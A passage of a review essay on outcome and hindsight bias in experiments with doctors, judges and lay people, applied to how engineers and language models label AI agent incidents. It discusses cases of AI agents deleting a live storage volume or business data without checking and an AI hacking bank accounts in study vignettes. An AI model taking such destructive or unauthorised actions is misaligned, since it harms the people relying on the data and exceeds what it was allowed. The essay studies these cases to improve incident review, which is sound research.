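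Kneer and Machery found a similar pattern using a story about a parent who leaves a two-year-old beside a filling bath to answer the phone. Among 566 people, those who read that the child drowned put the probability of an accident at 59% on average, compared with 47% for those who read that the child was fine. Those who read about the drowning were also more likely to say that the parent should have believed an accident was probable, but not significantly more likely to say that she did believe it. The outcome therefore changed their view of what she ought to have seen, which is what people judge when they call someone "unreasonable".

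### Reading one ending or both

People who see both endings side by side judge the two decisions much more alike than people who see only one. In Kneer and Machery's bath experiments, 196 people read one ending and 95 read both. In Kneer and Skoczeń's flood experiments, 169 read one and 84 read both.

| Study and judgment | Effect (*d*), one ending | Effect (*d*), both endings | Rated both people the same |
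|---|---|---|---|
| Kneer and Machery, wrongness | 0.44 | 0.16 | 89% |
| Kneer and Machery, blame | 0.39 | 0.24 | 87% |
| Kneer and Machery, punishment | 0.79 | 0.47 | 64% |
| Kneer and Skoczeń, blame | 0.70 | 0.49 | over 60% |
| Kneer and Skoczeń, punishment | 1.18 | 0.63 | 49% |

Except for punishment in the flood story, the effects that remain in the third column come from a minority of participants. For probability and negligence, about 80% of the people who read both flood endings rated the two farmers the same, counting probability ratings within five points of each other as equal.

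Kneer and Skoczeń take the contrast as evidence of an error. If people believed that an ending should affect how negligent someone was, they would still judge the two cases differently when they saw them side by side. Most don't, so by their own standard they make a mistake when they see only one ending. Punishment is the exception, since about half of people still punish the unlucky farmer more when only luck separates her from the other one. That looks more like a considered view than a mistake, although the effect is much larger among people who saw one ending, which suggests that they punish her more than even that view supports.

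People also widely support the principle in the abstract. Kneer and Machery asked 320 people to imagine two people who do exactly the same thing in the same frame of mind, but chance alone gives one of them a very bad outcome. Of the 320, 83% agreed that the two were equally blameworthy. This seems to conflict with the operation replication, in which most people said they should take the outcome into account. But that was a different question, and people may have taken "the outcome" of an operation to mean what it could lead to, which is reasonable to consider.

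The argument from comparison is weaker when the story doesn't state the risk. A single ending is then fair evidence about how often the river floods, but someone who reads about two identical farms, one flooded and one dry, should estimate the same risk for both. Even a perfect reasoner's answers would therefore depend on the ending if they read only one, but would be equal for both farms if they read both. The comparison shows that people don't think luck itself makes someone negligent, but not how much of the single-ending effect is a mistake. The operation replication is better evidence on that point because it stated the risk and checked that people had read it.

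### When people assume carelessness

Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin (2023) give negligence an even larger role in *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments*. They argue that people who read about an accident assume someone was careless unless the story rules it out, and assume more carelessness when the harm is worse. In an earlier experiment by Nobes and Martin, people judged a driver equally negligent whether they had read that she was negligent or had no information about her care. Most stories in this field leave out what precautions anyone took, so an apparent effect of the outcome may be an effect of the carelessness readers assume.

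The first experiment, with 300 people, used a story about a man named Garmess, who comes home to an empty house, hears noises upstairs, and kills the person he finds in his daughter's bedroom. The victim turns out to be either a burglar or his daughter's boyfriend, whom Garmess has never met. Garmess uses either a baseball bat or a gun, and the experimenters expected people to consider the gun more negligent. After allowing for the other factors, the victim's identity explained about 19% of the variation in how negligent people thought Garmess was, while the choice of weapon explained about 4%. Perceived negligence strongly predicted blame, wrongness and punishment. In the second experiment, with 241 people, the contrast between harm and no harm was sharper, and the outcome also had a strong direct effect on punishment.

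Nobes and colleagues consider whether people who infer negligence from harm are showing hindsight bias or updating reasonably, given that they have no log of what happened. Updating works well as an explanation when the story gives no details about a driver, but less well for Garmess, who took the same steps in the same order whoever was behind the door. A defender of updating might say that Garmess must have missed a clue, since a visitor with keys would not have broken the lock, but the story mentions no such clue.

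The direct effect of an outcome on punishment can be very large. In Nobes and Martin's driving experiment, a woman steers her car through a pile of leaves. Only 3.1% of people wanted to send her to jail when the pile hid some sticks, compared with 79.8% when it hid two children. A company that asks its reviewers how strongly to penalize an agent's action may get answers based largely on the damage, even from people who would judge fairly whether the action was reasonable.

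### From a short story to an agent's log

It is hard to say whether the effect would be larger or smaller for a reviewer with a full log, because the two situations differ in ways that would change it in opposite directions. A log leaves the reviewer less to guess, which should reduce any part of the effect that comes from missing information. But the operation replication suggests that much of the effect would remain, since its readers were told the odds and still rated the decision lower when the operation failed.

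Hindsight bias may be stronger in reviews of long agent logs than in Fischhoff's experiment. Everyone in that experiment read the whole 150-word passage, so the ending could change how relevant each fact seemed but not which facts they read. A reviewer who skims a long log for whatever explains the damage may never read the entries that made the action look sensible. An experiment that puts every fact on one page can't measure this effect.

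These experiments isolate the effect of luck by assigning endings at random, but real accidents don't happen at random. Careless actions probably cause a disproportionate share of accidents, so a real reviewer who becomes suspicious after one will be right more often than a participant in Kneer and Skoczeń's study. The experiments measure how much an ending changes people's judgments. That isn't enough to estimate how many post-incident labels are wrong, which also depends on how often agents act carelessly and how much the logs reveal.

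A shift on a seven-point scale is also hard to translate into labels. If a team calls an action unreasonable only when a reviewer rates it below zero, a drop in the average rating from 1.8 to 0.5 will leave many verdicts unchanged and reverse others, depending on how widely the ratings spread. Kamin and Rachlinski's yes-or-no verdicts avoid this problem, but they come from 76 students in one experiment. The participants in all these studies were amateurs judging a stranger in a story, without a written standard for reviewing incidents or a colleague to check their work.

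## Experiments with doctors, investigators and judges

Doctors and judges review other people's decisions as part of their work and have professional standards to apply, so they are the closest human parallel to people who label agent incidents. Researchers have tested them in much the same way as students and online volunteers. Most of these professionals judged a decision more harshly when it had ended badly. The main exception is a group of judges who ruled on a police search.

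### Doctors rating other doctors

Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 practicing anesthesiologists to review 21 cases in which a patient was injured under anesthesia. For each case, the researchers wrote a second version that changed only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Reviewers rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge, using their own sense of reasonable and prudent practice.

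Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one cut the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and changing a permanent injury to a temporary one raised it by 28. The effect was significant in 15 of the 21 pairs. Every patient in the study was harmed, so these differences come only from how severe the injury was.

The anesthesiologists were also more willing to give a verdict at all when the injury was severe, according to *Hindsight bias and outcome bias in the social construction of medical negligence* (Hugh and Dekker, 2009), a review of the legal and medical literature. If people who review agent logs do the same, they will more often answer "can't tell" when the damage was slight. A team that discards the undecided cases would then lose mostly mild ones.

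Caplan's design can't separate the effect of a bad ending from the effect of a better one. Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, solved this by adding a group that read no ending. They gave 191 Dutch doctors, mostly emergency physicians, four cases in which the quality of care ranged from excellent to poor. This is the share of doctors who rated the care as adequate in three of the cases:

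| Case | Quality of care, set in advance | Bad ending | No ending | Good ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain | Good | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Trauma | Below average | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Chest pain | Poor | 5% | 8% | 24% |

In the abdominal pain case, nearly all of the gap came from the bad ending. Doctors who read no ending were about as satisfied as those who read that the patient did well. In the chest pain case, the good ending had the larger effect. It tripled the share of doctors who called the care adequate, from 8% to 24%, while a bad ending made little difference because hardly anyone approved of the care to begin with. Each group had only about 64 doctors, and the margins of error for those two shares overlap slightly. Reviewers of agent logs could likewise condemn a sound action because it ended badly or approve a poor one because it ended well.

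The fourth case was a headache that the doctor had handled excellently, and the ending didn't affect the ratings. Plaum and colleagues suggest that this was because everyone recognized the bad outcome as rare. Doctors put its chance at 8.0% after reading that it had happened and 6.6% after reading no ending. In the abdominal pain case, a bad ending raised the estimate from 14.9% to 32.4%, so hindsight bias may explain part of the harsher ratings. Years of clinical experience didn't affect the ratings.

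### When the decision was a mistake either way

van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, tested 62 doctors in Rotterdam who supervise trainee doctors, or residents. Each supervisor scored six ambiguous cases, three with good endings and three with bad ones. In one case, a resident assumes that a patient who is short of breath has pneumonia and prescribes antibiotics, without considering or testing for a blood clot in the lung. The patient either recovers or gets worse because of an undiagnosed clot.

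On a ten-point scale, the residents scored an average of 6.26 when the outcome was good and 5.25 when it was bad. The Dutch pass mark is 6, so the average score was a pass or a fail depending on which disease the patient turned out to have.

The study had no group that rated the case without an ending, so the supervisors may have been too harsh after bad endings or too lenient when the patient recovered. The resident had overlooked the other diagnosis in both versions, so the 5.25 given after the bad ending may be the fairer score. If leniency is the larger problem, a company that reviews only its accidents will not find the mislabeled actions, because they will be among its near misses.

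The supervisors also wrote feedback, and 97% of their points were about the diagnostic process, not the result. They made 31% more criticisms after a bad outcome, but these were also about the steps the resident took. When they scored the residents again after writing the feedback, the scores barely changed. A company therefore can't tell from a reviewer's reasons whether the outcome influenced the label. The reasons may all be true and about what the agent did, even though the reviewer would have written fewer of them if nothing had gone wrong.

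A small study of psychiatric risk suggests how reviewers find these extra criticisms. Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*, asked groups of doctors in England and Wales to discuss a case based on a real homicide investigation. Halfway through, the doctors learned that the patient had died by suicide, had killed someone else, or had done no harm.

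The doctors kept the management plans they had already favored, but they appraised the case differently. After hearing of a homicide, they tended to point to passages about risk to others that they had paid less attention to before. Those who heard that nothing bad had happened thought much better of the original plan. These preliminary results come from ten participants, too few to estimate the size of the effect, but they resemble Fischhoff's finding about which facts students considered relevant.

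### People who investigate incidents

*Investigators are human too* (Lea, Budworth and colleagues, 2025) is closer to reviewing agent incidents, because its participants read an investigation's findings. The 212 participants were 100 members of the public, 71 healthcare staff and 41 experts in patient safety. Each read about three hospital incidents, one ending in little or no harm, one in severe harm and one in death. The researchers varied which ending each incident had.

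People held the staff slightly more responsible when the patient fared worse. Their average rating rose from 2.99 out of 5 after little or no harm to 3.25 after a death. They considered the incidents equally avoidable whatever the harm, with average ratings close to 4.

The flat avoidability ratings don't show that people resisted hindsight bias, because everyone knew that an incident had happened and only the resulting harm varied. That knowledge could have made the incident seem more avoidable in all three versions, and Lea and colleagues suggest that this may be why the ratings were so high. Testing this would require a group who judged the risk before anything had gone wrong.

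The same problem would affect a comparison of mild and severe agent incidents. When an agent deletes a live storage volume, reviewers know that the volume was in use, whether or not there was a backup. Comparing reviews of the incident with and without a backup would measure the effect of the lost data, but not the effect of knowing that the inventory was wrong.

Lea and colleagues conclude that expertise in patient safety reduces outcome bias without eliminating it, but their evidence for the reduction is weak. On average, the experts held staff less responsible than the public did, at 2.82 for experts with a clinical background, 2.66 for other experts and 3.67 for the public. However, a reviewer who is more lenient overall can still be influenced just as strongly by the outcome.

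The recommendations are a better test. For each incident, participants could choose from eight, two of them punitive. The share who chose a punitive one rose from 14.6% after little or no harm to 24.4% after a death among the experts, and from 25% to 34% among the public. The increases are about the same size, and the experts' increase amounts to four people, so the study can't establish that experts were less biased.

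### Lawyers and judges on negligence

Strohmaier and colleagues ran the largest experiments on professionals, with 1,729 insolvency specialists. About half were lawyers, and more than 80% investigated or decided directors' liability in their work. The participants read about a new chief executive, hired to save a struggling company, whose rescue plan worried shareholders because of its high risks.

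In the first study, half of the participants read nothing further and half read that the company had gone bankrupt. The researchers analyzed 633 answers after dropping people who had read too quickly. Participants rated the plan on an 11-point scale, with higher numbers meaning a worse plan. The average rating was 4.83 among those who read no ending and 6.19 among those who read about the bankruptcy, a *d* of about 0.66. The researchers also asked how likely bankruptcy had been when the executive presented the plan, and told those who knew the ending to ignore it. The average estimates were 48.5% without the ending and 52.1% with it, a smaller difference (*d* = 0.20).

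The specialists therefore thought much less of the plan after the bankruptcy, though they considered it only slightly riskier. That looks more like outcome bias than hindsight bias. If the same is true of people who label agent incidents, giving them an accurate error rate for the inventory would correct only a small part of the problem.

The second study, with 836 people after exclusions, added a version in which the company recovered. On a seven-point scale of how bad the plan was, the average rating was 2.53 when the company recovered, 3.63 when no ending was given and 4.46 when it went bankrupt. The gap between recovery and bankruptcy is a *d* of about 1.6, compared with 1.10 among lay people who rated the physician's decision to operate. The larger gap doesn't mean that lawyers are more biased than lay people, because the lay participants knew the odds, while the specialists could reasonably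 infer some of the plan's risk from how it ended.

The results for legal responsibility were mixed. In the first study, the bankruptcy raised the specialists' agreement that the executive was responsible from 2.39 to 2.82 out of 7. In the second study, it had no significant effect (3.28 without an ending and 3.32 with one). But the no-ending group in that study read the full account of the bankruptcy before answering this question, then said how they would judge the executive if the case ended that way. Both groups were thinking about the same disaster, so their similar scores are poor evidence that the specialists resisted the bias. The researchers had also removed a question about negligence from the scale.

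Strohmaier and colleagues found that the bankruptcy affected ratings of the plan nearly twice as much among people who believed strongly in free will as among those who believed in it weakly. A happy ending produced no such difference. Because people who believe in free will also tend to want wrongdoers punished, the researchers suggest that the desire to blame someone causes part of the bias. Reviewers may have less desire to blame software.

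Judges also show hindsight bias when they assess negligence. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarizes an experiment by Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan (2016) with 84 German judges (average age 31). The judges read a criminal case either with or without its outcome. Those who knew the outcome considered the harm more foreseeable and therefore found negligence more often. Unlike the insolvency specialists' bias, theirs worked mainly through foreseeability.

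When Oeberst and Goeckenjan asked whether harm in general had been foreseeable, rather than the particular harm that occurred, judges who knew the outcome and judges who didn't gave similar answers. The researchers suspect the question was too vague, since those who knew the outcome would have had that harm in mind while the others had to imagine one. Alternatively, the judges may have agreed about how dangerous the conduct was, and hindsight may only have made the particular accident look predictable.

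An earlier American experiment found a large effect but is harder to interpret. In *Inside the Judicial Mind*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001) tested 167 federal magistrate judges. One case concerned a prisoner who had sued over negligent medical care. The trial court dismissed the suit and ordered him to get permission before filing any more claims, and he appealed. Each judge was told that the appeals court had upheld the order, struck it down or asked for a lighter penalty, and then said which of the three results had been most likely.

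Of the judges who read that the appeals court had upheld the order, 81.5% picked that result, compared with 27.8% of those who read that the court had struck the order down. But an appeals court's ruling is good evidence of what the law supports, and the question included no instruction to disregard it. Some of the difference may therefore be the reasonable kind of updating that Hedden defends.

*Blinking on the Bench* (2007), a later article by the same three researchers, describes another problem they gave to magistrate judges, which bears directly on inferring carelessness from harm. A barrel falls from a warehouse and injures a passerby. Workers secure barrels negligently once in 1,000 times. A negligently secured barrel has a 90% chance of breaking loose, and a safely secured one has a 1% chance. The chance that negligence caused the accident is

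(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 8.3%.

About 40% of the judges chose the right range, 0–25%. About another 40% put the chance above 75%, apparently mistaking the chance of an accident after negligence for the chance of negligence after an accident. An incident reviewer who makes the same mistake will blame the agent for most accidents even if the agent is almost always careful. Doctors did worse than the judges on a nearly identical medical problem, with fewer than 20% answering correctly.

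### Judges who set the outcome aside

Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005), in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, found that judges could ignore the result of a police search. In the study's case, an officer outside a rock concert approaches a parked BMW and smells what he believes is burnt methamphetamine. He sees eye drops, a map and empty beer cans inside, but no drugs.

One group of judges decided whether to give the officer a warrant to search the trunk. The other group learned that he had searched it without a warrant and found ten pounds of methamphetamine and a gun used in a murder that day, and they decided whether to admit the evidence. Both rulings depended on whether the officer had probable cause, meaning adequate grounds for a search, before he opened the trunk. In the first group, 23.9% of judges found probable cause, compared with 27.7% in the second. The difference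 was not statistically significant.

The judges in these experiments weren't good at ignoring forbidden information in general. Settlement demands, privileged conversations with lawyers and a plaintiff's criminal record all influenced their decisions, even when the judges themselves had ruled the information inadmissible. Something about the search explains why they did better in that case.

Small samples are unlikely to explain the result on searches, though they may explain some of the other disagreements between studies of judges. Strohmaier and colleagues say that studies of legal professionals have generally been too small, and a small study can easily miss a real effect. But Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich (2011) returned to the question in *Probable Cause, Probability, and Hindsight*, with experiments on 900 judges, and Strohmaier and colleagues cite that article in support of the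 same conclusion.

*Blinking on the Bench* offers two other explanations. The first is that judges had to make a ruling in the search problem but a prediction in the appeal problem, and being asked to predict may have invited a quick guess. This can't be the whole explanation, because the German judges were also deciding a legal question and still showed the bias.

The second explanation is that the complex, detailed rules governing searches make judges wary of trusting their intuition. Oeberst and Goeckenjan would dispute the role of intuition, because they argue that hindsight bias comes from effortful reasoning about causes and doesn't occur when people lack the mental resources for it. The Rotterdam supervisors' scores barely changed after they had written out their feedback, which also suggests that more thought isn't enough to remove the bias.

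The rules may instead have helped by letting judges compare facts such as a suspicious smell and some eye drops with the facts of earlier cases, without estimating how likely the trunk was to contain drugs. Negligence law also gives judges a test, but part of that test is whether the harm was foreseeable, and hindsight distorts that judgment.

If this is right, the wording of a labeling standard matters a great deal. "Did the agent list the machines using the volume before deleting it?" leaves much less room for hindsight bias than "Could the agent have foreseen the loss?", because a reviewer can look up the answer in the decision-time record. The company would have to write the question about listing machines before the accident, though, because hindsight can also bias the choice of check. This is a guess, since none of these experiments compared the two kinds of question.

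The design of the search experiment may also have hidden some bias. The judges who knew about the drugs considered an officer who had searched without a warrant, while the others considered one who had asked for permission. If judges are stricter with officers who don't ask, that strictness could have canceled out the effect of knowing about the drugs.

### Experts compared with lay people

Few studies give professionals and lay people the same case, and their results conflict. Strohmaier and colleagues report that Hastie and Viscusi (1998) found judges less affected by hindsight bias than mock jurors. *Blinking on the Bench* cites a 1999 study by Viscusi that found little hindsight bias among judges at a law and economics conference. Judges who attend such a conference may be unusually comfortable weighing costs and probabilities, so they may not be typical.

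Strohmaier and colleagues report that a meta-analysis by Guilbault and colleagues found no difference in hindsight bias between experts and non-experts. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich thought their judges were somewhat less prone than lay people to two of the five errors they tested, but hindsight bias was not one of the two. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* mentions earlier work suggesting that seniority weakens outcome bias, though Plaum and colleagues found no benefit from experience among their doctors.

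Published research may also make professionals look worse than they are. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2017) reviewed studies of judges in *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers* and warn that researchers have probably focused too much on judges' failings. They add that no study gives a usable estimate of how many real cases such errors affect.

The kind of standard a reviewer applies when labeling may matter more than the reviewer's expertise. The anesthesiologists were experts, but they relied on their own sense of prudent practice, and their ratings changed by about 30 percentage points when the injury was more severe. An engineer who labels agent logs without a written standard similarly relies on their own judgment. The judges who ignored the drugs in the trunk had detailed rules to apply and regular practice ruling on evidence after learning what the police had found, and few people who review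 agent incidents have either.

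## Experiments in which a machine made the decision

The experiments described so far asked people to judge doctors, drivers, farmers and police officers. A reviewer who labels an AI agent's action is judging software, which could change how much the outcome affects the judgment. The damage might count for more if people have less sympathy for a program than for a colleague, or for less if they see little point in blaming a program and look for a responsible person instead. The few experiments that varied the outcome of a machine's decision produced conflicting results on this question.

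### The groundwater experiment

In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) had 513 Americans each read one of 12 versions of a story about Jarvis, who manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a new fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot with artificial intelligence that could make its own decisions. The story also said whether Jarvis knew about the pollution. Either a dry season left the fertilizer at full strength and many people became seriously ill, or heavy rain diluted it and nobody did. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how wrong the action was and how much blame Jarvis deserved.

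Knowledge had the largest effect on blame, accounting for about 22% of the variation once the other factors were set aside (partial eta squared). The outcome had no significant effect overall because its effects on different agents canceled out. People blamed the employee and the company more after harm, at least when Jarvis hadn't known about the pollution. They blamed the robot less after harm than after the lucky rain, which Stuart and Kneer call the inverse outcome effect.

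There is strong evidence that the ending affected blame differently for different agents (*p* < 0.001), although this difference accounted for only about 4% of the variation. The evidence that harm lowered the robot's blame is weaker. The drop was barely significant when the robot knew about the pollution (*p* = 0.047) and not significant when it didn't (*p* = 0.078). With about 43 people per version, both values correspond to a *d* of roughly 0.4. The two comparisons used different participants, and combining them gives a *p* of about 0.008, so the reversal is more convincing than either result suggests alone. But the researchers found it surprising, so it needs replication more than a predicted result would.

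A limited search found no direct replication. Kneer and Stuart (2021), in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, used a similar story about an AI system and a risky fertilizer, but they asked whether people blame AI because they think it can have a guilty mind.

Blame is also a poor stand-in for a post-incident label, which is a judgment of the action. Wrongness ratings are closer, and people rated the action about equally wrong whether a human, a company or a robot had done it. Harm made the action seem slightly more wrong overall, with an effect of about 2%. The size of that effect also differed between agents. Stuart and Kneer gave this difference little attention because it accounted for only 2.5% of the variation, but the corresponding figure for blame, on which their main finding rests, was not much higher at 4%.

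The ending may also have affected what people thought the robot knew. Among people told that Jarvis knew about the pollution, those who read about the harm were less willing to say Jarvis knew when Jarvis was a robot than when Jarvis was a human (*p* = 0.027). There was no such gap among those who read about the lucky rain. The overall test for this pattern wasn't significant, so it may be due to chance. If it is real, an outcome can distort people's judgment of what an agent knew even when the story tells them.

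### Why harm might reduce blame

Stuart and Kneer favor the explanation that people want to hold someone responsible for serious harm and find a robot an unsatisfying candidate. After an accident, people hold back from blaming the robot so that the responsible human doesn't escape blame. When nobody is hurt, they have less need to find that human, so they blame the robot freely. There are two other explanations. People may use blame to teach, and after harm would rather teach the human behind the machine. Or they may use blame to make an example of someone, which wouldn't deter other robots.

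The experiment can't test any of these explanations because participants rated only Jarvis. It would not have detected blame moving from the robot to the farming company after the harm.

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, ran three studies with 1,153 people on harmful decisions by AI systems. Considerations of harm and fairness increased blame for the systems' designers and users but had little or no effect on blame for the systems. Blame for the systems depended mostly on whether a participant thought it made sense to blame a machine at all. However, a more harmful decision can also be a worse decision, so these studies don't isolate the effect of luck.

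*Hiding Behind Machines*, a 2021 study, found that people may judge someone more leniently after a bad outcome if that person had delegated the task to a machine instead of another person. This is evidence against the idea that harm makes people look for a human to blame, since the person who delegated the task would have been an obvious candidate.

More severe harm can also increase blame for a machine. Stuart and Kneer cite an experiment by Hong in which people blamed AI drivers more than human drivers for the same accidents, and the gap widened as the harm increased. All of Hong's stories involved an accident, whereas the groundwater experiment compared harm with harm avoided by luck. People might be reluctant to blame a machine once there is harm and still blame it more for a severe accident than for a mild one, but no single experiment has tested both.

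The groundwater results count against the theory that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their results. Knowledge affected how wrong people thought the robot's action was about as much as it did for the human and the company, and harm did not increase the robot's blame. Lima and colleagues also cite work by Hidalgo and colleagues that is compatible with the theory, in which people saw the same action as differently harmful depending on whether a human or a machine performed it.

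Stuart and Kneer warn that if people's blame trains a robot, the inverse outcome effect could teach it to prefer riskier actions. Suppose people give a risky action 4 points of blame when it does no harm and 3 when it does. An action with a 1% chance of harm then gets 3.99 points on average, and one with a 50% chance gets 3.5, so a robot trained to avoid blame would choose the more dangerous one. This assumes that people also review risky actions that do no harm. If they review only the accidents, the averages are 0.03 and 1.5, and training favors the safer action. Companies that label actions only after incidents are closer to the second case, but their labels would miss most of the risky actions.

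### Credit for a warning, blame for a bad day

Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, also varied whether the outcome was a crash or a crash avoided. They asked 746 people about a driver whose AI assistant gave warnings by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. People agreed more strongly that the active assistant was responsible when there was no crash, by 86 points on a scale from −100 to 100 (*d* = 1.64). Their ratings of the driver differed by only 3 points.

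The researchers connect this to the inverse outcome effect, but there may be a simpler explanation. A warning that prevents a crash has contributed to the good result, while a warning that fails may have contributed little to the bad one, so people could reasonably give the assistant more credit than blame without misjudging the role of luck. In the groundwater story, by contrast, the robot did the same thing in both endings and the weather determined the outcome. Longin and colleagues also ran the two endings as separate stages of the study, so some of the gap may come from differences between the two groups of participants.

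Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023), in *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, found the usual pattern, in which worse results go with worse ratings. They reanalyzed two experiments in which people searched dangerous buildings in a simulation with a robot teammate. The robot entered each building first and advised the person whether to wear protective gear. Anyone who entered a dangerous building without it died in the simulation. The robot's sensor readings and advice followed a script, so people working with the same version got the same advice, and their results differed only because they made different choices about when to follow it.

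People who made more correct choices rated the robot as more benevolent. In the first experiment, which had 24 buildings and 199 usable responses, each additional correct choice was associated with a rating about 0.13 points higher on a seven-point scale. In the second, with 45 buildings and 159 people, the difference was 0.10 points per choice. People who made more correct choices also rated the robot's integrity higher in the first experiment but not in the second, and the link between correct choices and ratings of its ability was weak.

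Gurney and colleagues did not assign these outcomes at random, so the outcomes may not have caused the ratings. People who paid closer attention to the robot's explanations might have both made better choices and liked the robot more. The researchers controlled for how often each person followed the robot's advice, but that doesn't measure attention. They suggest that people who did badly rated the robot lower because they were in a bad mood, or because they found it more comfortable to blame the robot than themselves.

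That last possibility matters for incident review because the reviewer may have a stake in the verdict. In the storage-volume example, the engineer who moved the live database without updating the inventory might be asked to label the deletion, and calling the agent reckless would draw attention away from the outdated inventory. People reading about a fictional farm robot have no such motive, which may be one reason Gurney and colleagues' results differ from Stuart and Kneer's.

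### Dividing the blame when the harm is fixed

In several experiments from 2026, researchers told all participants about the same harm and varied who caused it or who else was involved. These experiments can't measure an outcome effect, but they show what else affects people's judgments of an AI agent after an incident.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) used a story in which an AI system hacks into bank accounts and causes financial losses. On average, people rated how far the AI could have foreseen the outcome at 69 out of 100 when the user had only asked it to make money, and at 52 when the user had told it to hack the accounts. The AI carried out the same hack in both versions, and an explicit instruction to hack should not make the losses harder to foresee. People's views of who was responsible seem to have influenced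 their ratings of what the AI could foresee.

The researchers also swapped the roles, so that an AI asked a human to make money and the human decided to hack the accounts. Participants gave the human 94 points of blame, compared with 74 for the AI that had made the same decision. As with the patient-safety experts, this leniency toward the machine doesn't rule out outcome bias.

The closest of these stories to an agent incident is in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* by Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026). They asked 199 American mock jurors to divide fault for harms involving generative AI between the AI, the company that deployed it, its user and the victim. Each juror judged two of four cases, one of which involved an AI system that deleted business data. In that case, 37% of the responses gave the AI some of the fault. One juror who gave it 65% explained that "it deleted important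 business data without checking with anyone first". That reason concerns the decision, and a reviewer could verify it from the decision-time record, but knowing that the data had been lost may have led the juror to give the missing check more weight.

Nguyen and colleagues then told the jurors that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. In 73% of the responses that had blamed the AI, at least part of its share went to the user or the victim rather than to the company that deployed it. Much of this came from jurors raising everyone else's share in proportion, but in 27% the user or the victim gained more than a proportional increase would explain.

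The options on a form can therefore change where people place fault. If an incident form asks only about the agent's action, reviewers may use the label for that action to express disapproval of a neglected inventory or overly broad permissions. A separate field for those failures might reduce the problem, though the mock-juror study didn't test this.

People also tend to assign more responsibility to a human who works with an AI. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which a two-member team at a lender made a mistake and nobody knew which member was to blame. Participants assigned the human about 7 to 14 more points out of 100 when the teammate was an AI than when it was another person, partly because they thought the AI had less autonomy.

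One of these experiments, with 602 people, varied how serious the mistake was. The team had either falsified clients' finances and lent them more than they could repay, or mixed up file numbers and caused another team to work overtime. Severity had no significant effect on how people split the responsibility (*p* = 0.359). But the two versions differed in the mistake itself as well as the outcome, and neither mistake was harmless. People also answered with sliders that ran from one teammate to the other, which couldn't measure whether the worse mistake made them judge both teammates more harshly.

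### Blaming the wrong step

An agent may take hundreds of actions before any damage appears, so a reviewer also has to decide which action to label. Parakh and Feigh studied a related problem in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026). Their 26 participants each played six rounds of a naval strategy game, with one AI advising them on attack and another on defense. Players made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes and saw the final score only at the end.

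The score depended mainly on when players sent aircraft to defend. But after a bad result, many left their defense unchanged and delayed their attack, although its timing mattered less. The researchers interpret this as players blaming the wrong part of their decision. An incident reviewer who starts from the damage could similarly label the most conspicuous action, such as a deletion, when the mistake came earlier, such as accepting a stale inventory entry.

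This is only suggestive evidence about reviewers. The players' own choices produced the results, and the study measured changes in strategy, not blame. Any round that followed one of the hardest rounds was also easier, so some players may have been adapting to a new opponent. Players had 30 seconds to decide, whereas a reviewer can go back through the log.

### The missing experiment

A limited search found no study in which reviewers read logs of a language-model agent that were identical except for the ending. This is the main gap in the evidence on outcome bias in post-incident labels. The groundwater experiment varies luck properly, but its participants read a few sentences about a farm robot and were told what it knew. Someone reviewing a log has to work out what the agent knew from tool calls and their outputs. The reviewer also has to judge a particular action instead of deciding how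 much blame a robot deserves, and may be an engineer who knows the system well.

Researchers could easily run this experiment using the log of the storage-volume deletion, cut off just before the agent deletes the volume. One group of engineers would see only that record. A second group would also learn that the volume was empty, and a third that it held the live order database. All three would judge whether deleting the volume without a further check was reasonable, given what the agent knew or could readily have checked. Telling half of each group the inventory's error rate would help separate outcome bias from hindsight bias.

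To test whether it matters that the decision-maker is a machine, the researchers could show other engineers the same commands and attribute them to a human administrator. They would have to remove the agent's written reasoning from both versions, or rewrite it as the administrator's notes. About 100 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* = 0.4 between two endings. It would take about 200 per group to have the same chance of detecting that the ending's effect differs by *d* = 0.4 between the agent and the administrator.

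Until someone tests this directly, there is no good basis for assuming that reviewers of AI agents are less affected by outcomes than reviewers of people. The best evidence that they might be is the inverse outcome effect, but it comes from one experiment and concerns blame, not labels. Even if the effect holds for labels, reviewers would still be biased, but in the other direction, judging an agent too leniently because its action did harm.

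## Language models as reviewers of agent failures

Language models label many agent logs because the logs take so much work to read. A model might judge more fairly than the engineers who wrote the outdated inventory, because it has no colleague to protect and no work of its own to defend. But Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, argue that models probably pick up human biases from the human writing they are trained on.

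### Estimates made with the ending in view

Malberg and colleagues wrote 1,000 tests for each of 30 biases and gave them to 20 models. In the hindsight bias tests, a model reads what independent evaluators thought of a quantity and then assesses their estimate of it on a percentage scale. In one version, the model also learns the true value, which the evaluators didn't know. The model shows hindsight bias if its answer moves toward the true value.

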